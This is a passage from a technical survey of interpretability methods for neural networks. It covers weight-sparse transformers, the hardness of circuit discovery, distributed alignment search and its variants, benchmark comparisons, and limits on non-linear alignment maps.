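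The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The network starts dense, with almost all weights nonzero, and the procedure gradually lowers that share over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

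To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training distribution. When the researchers instead fixed only the units in the circuit at their averages, performance got much worse.

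The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network.

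Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because a small circuit could still be hard to understand.

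The researchers analyzed only three tasks by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. They say their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than holding a unit at its average. Causal scrubbing swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If that multiple held for the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, training a sparse version from scratch would take 5.8 million to 58 million H100 hours instead of 58,000.

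A network with so few nonzero weights costs more to train than a dense one, partly because of the hardware. Chips such as the H100 are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, at up to 989 trillion operations per second. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks, so they have to run on the chip's other circuits, which perform only about 60 trillion. Training also has to compute gradients for weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become large enough to keep after the next update. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't think this kind of sparse network will ever be as efficient as a dense one.

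Finding the circuits takes additional compute. For each combination of model and task, the researchers ran 256 searches to tune the settings of their pruning method, which would come to 5,120 searches for one model on all 20 tasks. The searches train a mask over the units without changing the model's weights.

### From sparse models back to existing ones

A sparse model trained from scratch is a different network from any that people already use, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect one to an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two models before each layer. The training penalises translation errors. It also runs inputs through part of one model and then the rest of the other, and penalises any difference from the dense model's own output.

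Gao and colleagues then changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one was correct. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and both experiments used four-layer models and hand-picked channels. Bridges also require training a whole sparse model, so they don't avoid the cost of training. The researchers suggest reducing it by training the bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception.

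Later work has supported the claim about readability more than it has reduced the cost of training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary dense model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained sparse models with about 416 million parameters to choose steps in formal mathematical proofs, but set at most 90% of the weights to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

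Other researchers avoid most of the training by starting from a trained model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further so that its attention layers use fewer connections. In GPT-2, only some of the important attention heads were the same before and after this training. The paper treats this as an expected result of reorganising the computation, which is reasonable if the goal is a more readable model. But for someone who wants to understand the original GPT-2, this change poses the same problem as IIT.

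In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original weights by approximating a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. A and B are joined by a row of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs, so a researcher can score these units and remove them one by one. Fitting A and B took less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to train their replacements, for the same increase in the model's loss. The method worked for a single matrix in models with up to 27 billion parameters. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2, they did some training, fine-tuning the nonzero values of A and B because small errors in each matrix can add up.

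### Why exhaustive search is no escape

In principle, a researcher could avoid training altogether by testing every possible alignment in the original network. But suppose that a layer has 512 units and we want to find the 256 that matter. The number of ways to choose them is

512! / (256! × 256!) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵²

A computer that had tested a trillion choices of which units to keep every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹ by now. If the search must also decide whether each of the 512 units belongs to one of two high-level variables or to neither, there are 3⁵¹², or about 2 × 10²⁴⁴, possibilities. If the alignment can also rotate the coordinates, there are infinitely many.

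Each choice of units also has to be tested on pairs of inputs, and the number of ordered pairs is the square of the number of inputs. A set of 50,000 examples has 2.5 billion pairs, so the million pairs in the worked estimate are 0.04% of them. Sampling mostly solves this problem, because 10,000 random pairs will usually give an estimate of IIA within one percentage point of the true value, no matter how many pairs there are in total. Sampling helps much less with choosing the units, because a few thousand random subsets are very unlikely to include the best one.

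A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to order 1,000 names, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try every order. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers and are also part of every standard transformer.

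Adolfi and colleagues study the problem of finding a circuit, within a size limit, that on its own produces the same output as the full network on a single input. This is NP-complete, so a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network would also lead to polynomial-time methods for many famous problems that have no known ones. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder still. Another of their problems, which is close to an interchange intervention, is to find a small set of units such that copying their activations from one run into several others always gives the output of the first run. This is also NP-hard. They show that these problems remain hard even when the network is shallow, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest one.

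These are worst-case results, so they don't show that circuits in any particular trained network are hard to find. Training a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the full network. Their theorems are about finding circuits rather than aligning a network with a high-level model, so they apply to the search for abstractions only by analogy.

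Some less ambitious questions are easy, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is one that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. We can find one by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion still works, and the last neuron deleted is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron for a given input, but the circuit may contain many other neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC, which works in much the same way. ACDC can find circuits that are useful without being minimal or working on all inputs.

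### Four degrees of training

Several methods fall between exhaustive search and IIT. Distributed alignment search, for example, leaves the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of its internal states. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) uses formulas to score each unit from measurements on a calibration set. Both methods are "without retraining", but distributed alignment search still has to train the rotation, while the scoring formulas require no training.

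| Degree | What changes or is fitted | Which network the result describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | All the weights | A new network | Weight-sparse transformers |
| Fine-tuning | The weights of an existing network | A changed version of it | IIT on BERT |
| Auxiliary training | Extra parameters beside a frozen network | The original, seen through the extra parameters | Distributed alignment search |
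| Closed-form scoring | Nothing, because formulas give the scores | The original | Asiaee's unit scores |

Freezing the weights reduces the compute per step, but training a rotation at the swap still requires running the source up to the swap and the base through to the output. Gradients only have to go back as far as the swap, and the network's own weights don't need any. By the same rules of thumb as before, this takes about two forward passes, or two thirds of a unit, wherever the swap is. IIT with a swap halfway up takes 2.5 units, so freezing the weights reduces compute on the same data by a little less than fourfold, and the million pairs would take about 1.9 hours instead of 7.3. Training with frozen weights also needs much less memory. Closed-form scoring reduces compute much further, mainly because it uses a thousand examples instead of a million.

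The degree of training doesn't always predict how much compute a method needs. In the experiments with bridges, the dense model can stay frozen, so the work counts as auxiliary training. But the extra part is a complete sparse model, which takes far more compute to train than a dense one of similar ability. Fine-tuning a small model with IIT changes the model itself, yet may take minutes. The degree does show whether the researcher has changed the network being explained.

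A network can change after the scoring is finished, even if nobody retrains it. If a researcher uses the scores to replace half of a layer with constants, or replaces a matrix with a factored one, the result is a different network. The researcher then has to measure how much its behaviour has changed, including its behaviour under interventions.

### Does discovery require retraining?

Asiaee introduces the scoring method by claiming that discovering causal abstractions "typically demands brute-force interchange interventions or retraining". The brute-force part fits the early work fairly well, since the 2021 study of BERT tested every pairing on its list.

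The part about retraining is weaker. IIT induces causal structure in a network rather than discovering it. The 2021 analysis kept the trained BERT's weights fixed during the search for an alignment. Distributed alignment search, from 2023, also keeps the weights fixed, and it searches by gradient descent instead of testing every candidate. Asiaee cites the 2024 published version of the distributed alignment search paper as work on discovering alignments, but says that discovery in large pretrained networks still lacks a method that scales.

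That narrower claim is easier to defend, because a learned alignment needs many interchange interventions and a training run for every hypothesis and location. Replacing these with one pass over a calibration set would save a lot of computation. Asiaee describes the scores as a filter that takes little compute, not as an approximation of IIA, and still uses interchange interventions to check the abstractions that the filter selects. In the worked estimate, 10,000 of these checks take less than a minute, so they add little computation unless there are many candidates.

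Computing may not be the main bottleneck. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that listing candidate abstractions takes a lot of work, and that it is impossible for a system nobody understands. People can guess how a network might add two-digit numbers because they know how to add. They have no comparable guesses for a network that predicts how proteins fold, and retraining can't supply them.

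## Searching for an alignment while the weights stay fixed

A researcher who suspects that a network computes x + y as an intermediate step still has to find the internal states that represent x + y. In the adding network, swapping the single neuron H1 was enough because H1 holds only that sum. But trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries part of some other variable, so swapping whole neurons can't change that variable alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a rotation of a layer's activations and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. The network's weights stay fixed, so the result describes the original network.

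### Two neurons that share two variables

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce DAS with a network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs at an angle of 20 degrees:

- H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- score = H1 + H2 − 1.8

(0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) A positive score means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs:

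| Input (p, q) | H1 | H2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The high-level model has the variables V1 = p and V2 = q. Suppose we align V1 with H1 and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping V1 makes p true, and q is already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, the swap changes H1 from −0.34 to 0.60. H2 stays at 0.94, so the score is −0.26 and the network outputs "false". The swap fails because H2 also stores part of p, and that part still has its old value. Swapping both neurons wouldn't help, because it would copy q from the source too.

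Now take two new coordinates, which are the old ones turned back by 20 degrees:

- Y1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2
- Y2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2

Substituting the formulas for H1 and H2 gives Y1 = p and Y2 = q. The base has (Y1, Y2) = (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Replacing the base's Y1 with the source's gives (1, 1), and converting this back to neuron values gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. The score is now 0.08, so the network correctly outputs "true".

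With two variables to swap and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 swaps. Two fail when we swap neurons, for an IIA of 93.75%, and none fail when we swap rotated coordinates. The gap is small because this network is tiny, and it can be much larger in trained networks.

### Learning the rotation

We could read the 20-degree rotation off the weights of this network. In BERT, where each token has 768 numbers per layer, nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it from examples.

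Let h_b be the activations of the chosen layer on the base, and h_s its activations on the source. Let R be the rotation, and let P be a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The swap replaces h_b with

h_new = Rᵀ [ (I − P) R h_b + P R h_s ]

We rotate both sets of activations, take the first k coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotate the result back. The network then runs as usual from h_new. R has to be orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles and loses no information, and its transpose Rᵀ undoes it exactly. If R is the identity, the formula gives the ordinary swap of k neurons. When the high-level model has several variables, each one gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source.

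The training loss is the one from IIT, with the rotated coordinates Y in place of a group of neurons:

L(R) = Σ Loss( M(b, V ← s), N(b, Y ← s) )

IIT changes the weights of the network N until the swaps work. DAS keeps the weights fixed and changes only R to search for a place in N where the swaps already work.

Rotating the k swapped coordinates among themselves does not change the result of the swap. DAS therefore finds a k-dimensional subspace of the layer, and the individual axes inside it have no special meaning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching (swapping activations) in a transformed basis.

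### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues (2023) first tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural hypothesis is that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The network had three layers and made no errors on objects that were not in its training data.

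DAS trained the rotation on 640,000 examples and reached an IIA of 100% for this hypothesis in the first layer. A search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached at most 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. A rival hypothesis, in which the layer stores only the identity of the first object, scored close to the 50% expected by chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

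The other network was BERT, fine-tuned to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with or without a "not". The hypothesis has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for the negation. In layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 100% with 256 dimensions for each variable, or 512 of the layer's 768. Using the neurons closest to the learned directions instead gave 51%. The paper also gives scores for a search over blocks of neurons, but all nine are identical to those for the equality network, which is probably a copying error.

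Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation within each subspace to see what it contained. In BERT, the subspace for the word relation split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%, so BERT was apparently storing words such as "taxi" and "car" side by side. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the hypothesis passed even though the subspace held the two words rather than their relation. In the equality network, by contrast, the subspace for "the first pair matches" did not contain the identity of the first object, with an IIA of about 51%, so the network had computed something more abstract.

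DAS was slower than the small searches it outperformed. On one layer of the equality network, it took 502 seconds, while testing 32 blocks of neurons took 31 seconds. But testing every set of 16 of the 32 neurons would have taken about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, and could not have found a rotated direction.

### Learning how many coordinates to swap

With DAS, the researcher must choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. Trying every k in a layer with 1,024 dimensions could take 1,024 training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes this search by learning k along with the rotation.

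Instead of a fixed cut-off, each variable has a movable boundary. A rotated coordinate well inside the boundary comes entirely from the source, one well outside it comes from the base, and one near the boundary is a mixture. If a single variable occupies the coordinates from 0 up to a boundary β, the share of coordinate i that comes from the source is roughly

m_i = sigmoid( (β − i) / T )

where the sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and T sets how gradual the step is. Because the step is smooth, gradient descent can move β. T starts at 50 and falls to 0.1 during training, which sharpens the step, and for the final test every coordinate comes wholly from one run or the other.

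Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time. Suppose the base asks about $1.50 with limits of $2.50 and $7.50, and the source asks about $9.50 with limits of $3.50 and $8.50. The right answer to both is "no". But if we take "the amount is above the lower limit" from the source and put it into the base, the answer becomes "yes", because $1.50 is below the base's upper limit.

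They tested four hypotheses about Alpaca's method, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The pair of limits as a single interval | 72% | about 60% |

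Alpaca seems to check the amount against each limit. IIA can exceed the model's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state that leads to the correct answer. Each variable the method found needed only 5 to 10% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

The alignments also worked in new settings, which is stronger evidence than the scores. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 94% in training and 95% in the test. The alignment also held when they put irrelevant sentences in front of the question and when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". As a control, they ran the method on an untrained model of the same size. One alignment reached 69%, about what a model would score by always giving the most common answer, but it fell to 0% in the new settings.

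Each alignment used 20,000 training examples and took about 1.5 hours on one A100, an Nvidia chip older than the H100. The rotation had 16.8 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the model. The researchers applied it to one token at a time because a rotation across ten tokens would need 1.6 billion parameters, more than they could train on their hardware.

### Choosing where to intervene with a second network

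A language model has a separate set of activations for every token, so the researcher also has to decide which token's activations to swap. For facts about a city, people usually pick the last token of its name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to make this choice.

The hypernetwork takes a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and can also use the target model's activations on the base and the source. Suppose the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris". To choose the subspace to swap, it then produces a vector and uses it to reflect a shared set of directions. A reflection keeps the directions at right angles to each other, so they still define a valid subspace for DAS. If the swap works, the target model completes the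 base with "France".

The researchers tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using the RAVEL benchmark. RAVEL covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. Its score averages the share of swaps that change the intended attribute and the share that leave a different attribute unchanged, rather than reporting a plain IIA. A method that swaps everything about Paris into Vienna would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

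HyperDAS scored 84.7% with a separate hypernetwork for each kind of entity, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. Most of the gain came from cities and verbs, with almost none for Nobel laureates. A single hypernetwork for all kinds of entity scored 80.7%.

The best score calls for caution, because the version of HyperDAS that achieved it usually read from the last token of a city's name and wrote to the one before it. If a place in the network really holds the city's country, it should be possible both to read the country there and to write a new one there. When the researchers made HyperDAS treat the input it read from and the input it wrote to alike, the score fell to 76.9%, barely above DAS with a fixed token.

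The hypernetwork also learned to score well without locating anything. When the attribute queried in the base text was not the one to be swapped, it learned to do nothing, which gave the right answer whatever subspace it had chosen. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the text that identified the queried attribute. They also penalized pairing one source token with many base tokens, because a version without the penalty did well in training but failed when they allowed only one-to-one pairs.

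HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the version of DAS it replaces, measured over one pass through the training data for the country attribute. For all 23 attributes, it needs less memory, 68 GB compared with about 110 GB, because one hypernetwork handles them all. The full training set had about 420,000 examples. The researcher still picks the layer, and the scores above come from the best layer between 10 and 15.

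### How the methods compare on a shared benchmark

Each of these papers chose its own tasks and comparisons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). One of its two tracks concerns circuits, and the other measures how well a method locates a given causal variable.

The causal-variable track compares DAS with four simpler methods. One swaps the whole vector at a token. The other three learn a mask that selects which parts of the vector to swap. The parts are single neurons in one method, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns without using any high-level model.

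The tasks include multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the right answer, and two-digit addition, where it is the carried one. In the addition task, the base might be 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The source carries nothing, so swapping the carry into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. These are the IIAs for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent, first averaged over layers and then, in brackets, for the best layer:

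| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carried one | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
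| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

DAS does best in every column. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because DAS is the only method here that uses the high-level model to build its directions. The masks use the high-level model only to choose among existing directions. Autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons on most tasks, although people train sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful units.

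The results on addition were weak for every method. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, they were no better than chance. Perhaps neither model carries a one the way people do, or perhaps the models store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. A low IIA is consistent with either explanation.

The benchmark also includes a task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. The score is the squared error in predicting the model's preference between two names, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for the variable that tracks a name's position and 2.08 for the one that tracks the name itself, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole vectors. For the other tasks, the researchers removed every example on which the language model gave a wrong answer, with or without the changed input, so the IIAs don't show how the models make mistakes.

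Later in 2025, a shared task invited other teams to beat these scores, and one team entered two extensions of DAS in this track. Both add a non-linear function to the training of the rotation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simpler extension raised the average IIA on Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. It did not improve on DAS for the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps can be flexible enough to find a variable that isn't in the model, so they want further checks before the gains are treated as better explanations.

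### What the researcher still has to supply

All of these methods start from a hypothesis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where" because the researcher first decides what algorithm to look for and then searches for its location. Wu and colleagues tested four hypothesized algorithms on Alpaca and note that many others would also solve the task. If none of the four had fit, the researchers would have learned little about what Alpaca does.

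As with IIT, the researcher needs examples with counterfactual labels. A short program can produce them for prices, but for RAVEL, someone had to collect the country, language and time zone of thousands of cities. DAS used 640,000 examples for the equality network but only about 110 for the colour questions in the benchmark, where it still reached 91% in the best layer.

The largest cost is often the number of separate fits. A rotation that isolates one variable in layer 10 says nothing about layer 15, or about another variable. Without a method like HyperDAS, each token position needs its own fit as well, and researchers usually repeat each fit with several random starting points. The total is therefore

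fits = hypotheses × layers × token positions × starting points

and plain DAS multiplies this again by the number of subspace sizes. Wu and colleagues tested only 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, yet all their experiments together took about two weeks on 16 A100s. If the chips were busy throughout, that is roughly 5,400 chip-hours, or enough for about 3,600 fits. Even if an A100 does only a third as much work per hour as an H100, this is over 200 times the compute in the earlier estimate for a single IIT run on a model of this size. Running IIT at every one of these locations would have cost several times more still. Freezing the weights makes each attempt cheaper and keeps the original network intact, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

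A successful fit may also need further scrutiny, because researchers disagree about whether a learned direction can pass the test through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### When no single hypothesis fits every input

A network may use one method on some inputs and a different one on others, in which case a single high-level model would get a middling IIA however good the search was. In their 2021 work on BERT, Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis held. They treated each input as a point, joined two points if the swap worked in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every point was joined to every other. This shows where a hypothesis works but leaves the remaining inputs unexplained.

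In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) join several simple high-level models into one. The input determines which intermediate variables the combined model uses. For some inputs it uses none and computes the output directly from the input.

For example, suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z. On 600 of the 1,000 inputs it adds x and y first, on 300 it adds y and z first, and on the last 100 it does something we can't identify. A model that always adds x and y first is wrong about 400 inputs. A combined model can use x + y for the 600 and y + z for the 300, and make no claim about the intermediate steps for the other 100.

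Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger measure both the faithfulness and the strength of a combined model. Faithfulness is how well the interventions match, and strength is the number of inputs assigned to a high-level model with intermediate variables. Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a combined model that used no intermediate variables on any input would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. Assigning more inputs to a model with intermediate variables increases strength but can reduce faithfulness, since the interventions may not match on the added inputs.

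They tested the idea on GPT-2 small with arithmetic and true-or-false logic. At every level of faithfulness, the combined models explained more inputs than the simple ones did. A researcher who requires near-perfect matches can therefore keep a partial explanation and see which inputs it covers. A single average IIA would not show this. But someone still has to come up with the simple models to combine.

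## Why a high match score can be uninformative

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map with an exact inverse, including a nonlinear one computed by a second neural network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs. An IIA of 100% would then reveal nothing about how the network works.

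### What the proof assumes

The proof has five premises:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has this property, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.
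3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it. The setting doesn't have to occur on any real input. In theory, a language model may have tokens that it can never output, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable in the algorithm can have a neuron to itself, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
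5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The algorithm and the network both have to solve the task, so they agree as long as nobody intervenes, regardless of how the network reaches its answers.

### How the map does the network's work

Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it computes S = x + y as an intermediate step. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6).

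The alignment map translates a layer's activations into a code. In the proof, each coordinate of this code alone identifies the whole input. For example, the code for the base could be [123, 123] and the code for the source [456, 456]. The first coordinate stands for S, and the second is left over. The 456 in the source's first coordinate is enough to work out that S is 9, so that coordinate contains S along with everything else about the source.

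Swapping S gives the code [456, 123]. No ordinary input has a mixed code, meaning one with two different numbers in it, so we can choose which activations this code stands for. The high-level model's answer is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations that make the network output 12. Premise 3 guarantees that such activations exist. There are infinitely many of them, so each mixed code can have its own and the map still has an exact inverse. Doing this for every mixed code makes IIA 100%.

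If the hypothesis were instead about x alone, the right answer after the swap would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and we would assign [456, 123] to activations that output 9. The same network passes both tests because, in each case, the map computes the answer to the swap and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output.

A rotation can't do this, because it applies a single rule to all activations instead of assigning each mixed code separately. Sutter and colleagues accept that their construction is an extreme form of overfitting. The construction requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

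### Maps trained on real and random networks

Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map to find out what is learnable. The identity map swaps the neurons themselves, the linear map comes from distributed alignment search, and the non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network that is exactly reversible.

One of the three tasks was the equality task from the 2023 work on distributed alignment search. Another was completing a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. In the name task, the high-level variable is whether the first or the second name is repeated. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The language models were from the Pythia family and had 31 to 410 million parameters.

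In the third task, a network has to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects match. "B and (A or C)" always gives the same answer by a different route. Sutter and colleagues used IIT to train some networks to take one route and some to take the other, so they knew which explanation was right. These are the main results:

| Network | High-level model | Map | IIA |
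|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on equality | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Linear | Falls substantially in the third layer |
| Trained on equality | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Non-linear | Near-perfect in every layer |
| Trained on equality | Store the first object | All three | About 50% |
| Random weights, equality task | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Non-linear | Over 80% |
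| Pythia with random weights, all four sizes | Which name comes up again | Non-linear | 100% |
| Trained to use "(A and B) or (B and C)" | The right route / the wrong route | Linear | 100% / about 75% |
| Trained to use "(A and B) or (B and C)" | The right route / the wrong route | Non-linear | Almost no difference |
| Trained to use "B and (A or C)" | The right route / the wrong route | Linear | 100% / about 65% |
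| Trained to use "B and (A or C)" | The right route / the wrong route | Non-linear | 100% / 100% |

A Pythia model with random weights can't complete the sentences, and the two smallest models can't do it even after full training. The non-linear map must therefore have learned the method itself, using the model only as a store of information about the input. When the map was trained on the smallest random model, its loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, which would be odd if the map were only locating a variable that was already there.

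Networks trained with IIT are the clearest case because the right explanation is known. In these networks, a linear map could distinguish the right route from the wrong one, but a non-linear map could not.

In theory, a perfect map also exists for the hypothesis in the 50% row, but the trained maps fell well short of it. With 1,000 training examples, the RevNet memorised the swaps and reached an IIA of over 99% on those same examples. With 1.28 million, it couldn't learn a map that covered them all, and its IIA never got above 55%.

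### Four ways to limit the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. This assumes that networks store variables along straight directions in a layer, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables are stored differently. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle, but a linear search will miss any variable that no rotation can separate. This may have happened with the carried one in the addition task. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

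A researcher could instead allow non-linear maps but penalise complicated ones. This assumes that the network stores any variable it really uses simply enough for its later layers to read. Results from the largest Pythia model give this some support. An eight-layer RevNet reached a near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached it only later in training, and the linear map came close only when the model was fully trained. The map needed became simpler as the model learned, which the eight-layer map's IIA alone would not have shown. It is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers never settled the same debate about probes, according to Sutter and colleagues, who lean towards linear maps because of the Pythia results but say they can't justify this formally.

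Testing on held-out inputs assumes that a network stores a variable the same way across inputs, so that a map fitted to some of them will work on others. The result can depend heavily on which inputs are held out. In the main name-completion experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still reached 100% on the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because the test distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not. However, it doesn't show that the test could distinguish between two algorithms that a trained network might be using.

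The strictest option is to fix the map before looking at any swaps. A map that treats each neuron as a candidate variable, as in the earliest work on causal abstraction, can't learn the task. But it assumes that the network keeps different variables in different neurons, which can be false, as the example with two inputs tilted by 20 degrees shows. A researcher can also use other knowledge of the network to fix a direction in advance, but only if someone has already studied it.

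Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. Linear maps are reasonable when there is independent evidence that the network stores the variables of interest linearly. Without that evidence, the researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### A dormant direction that passes the test

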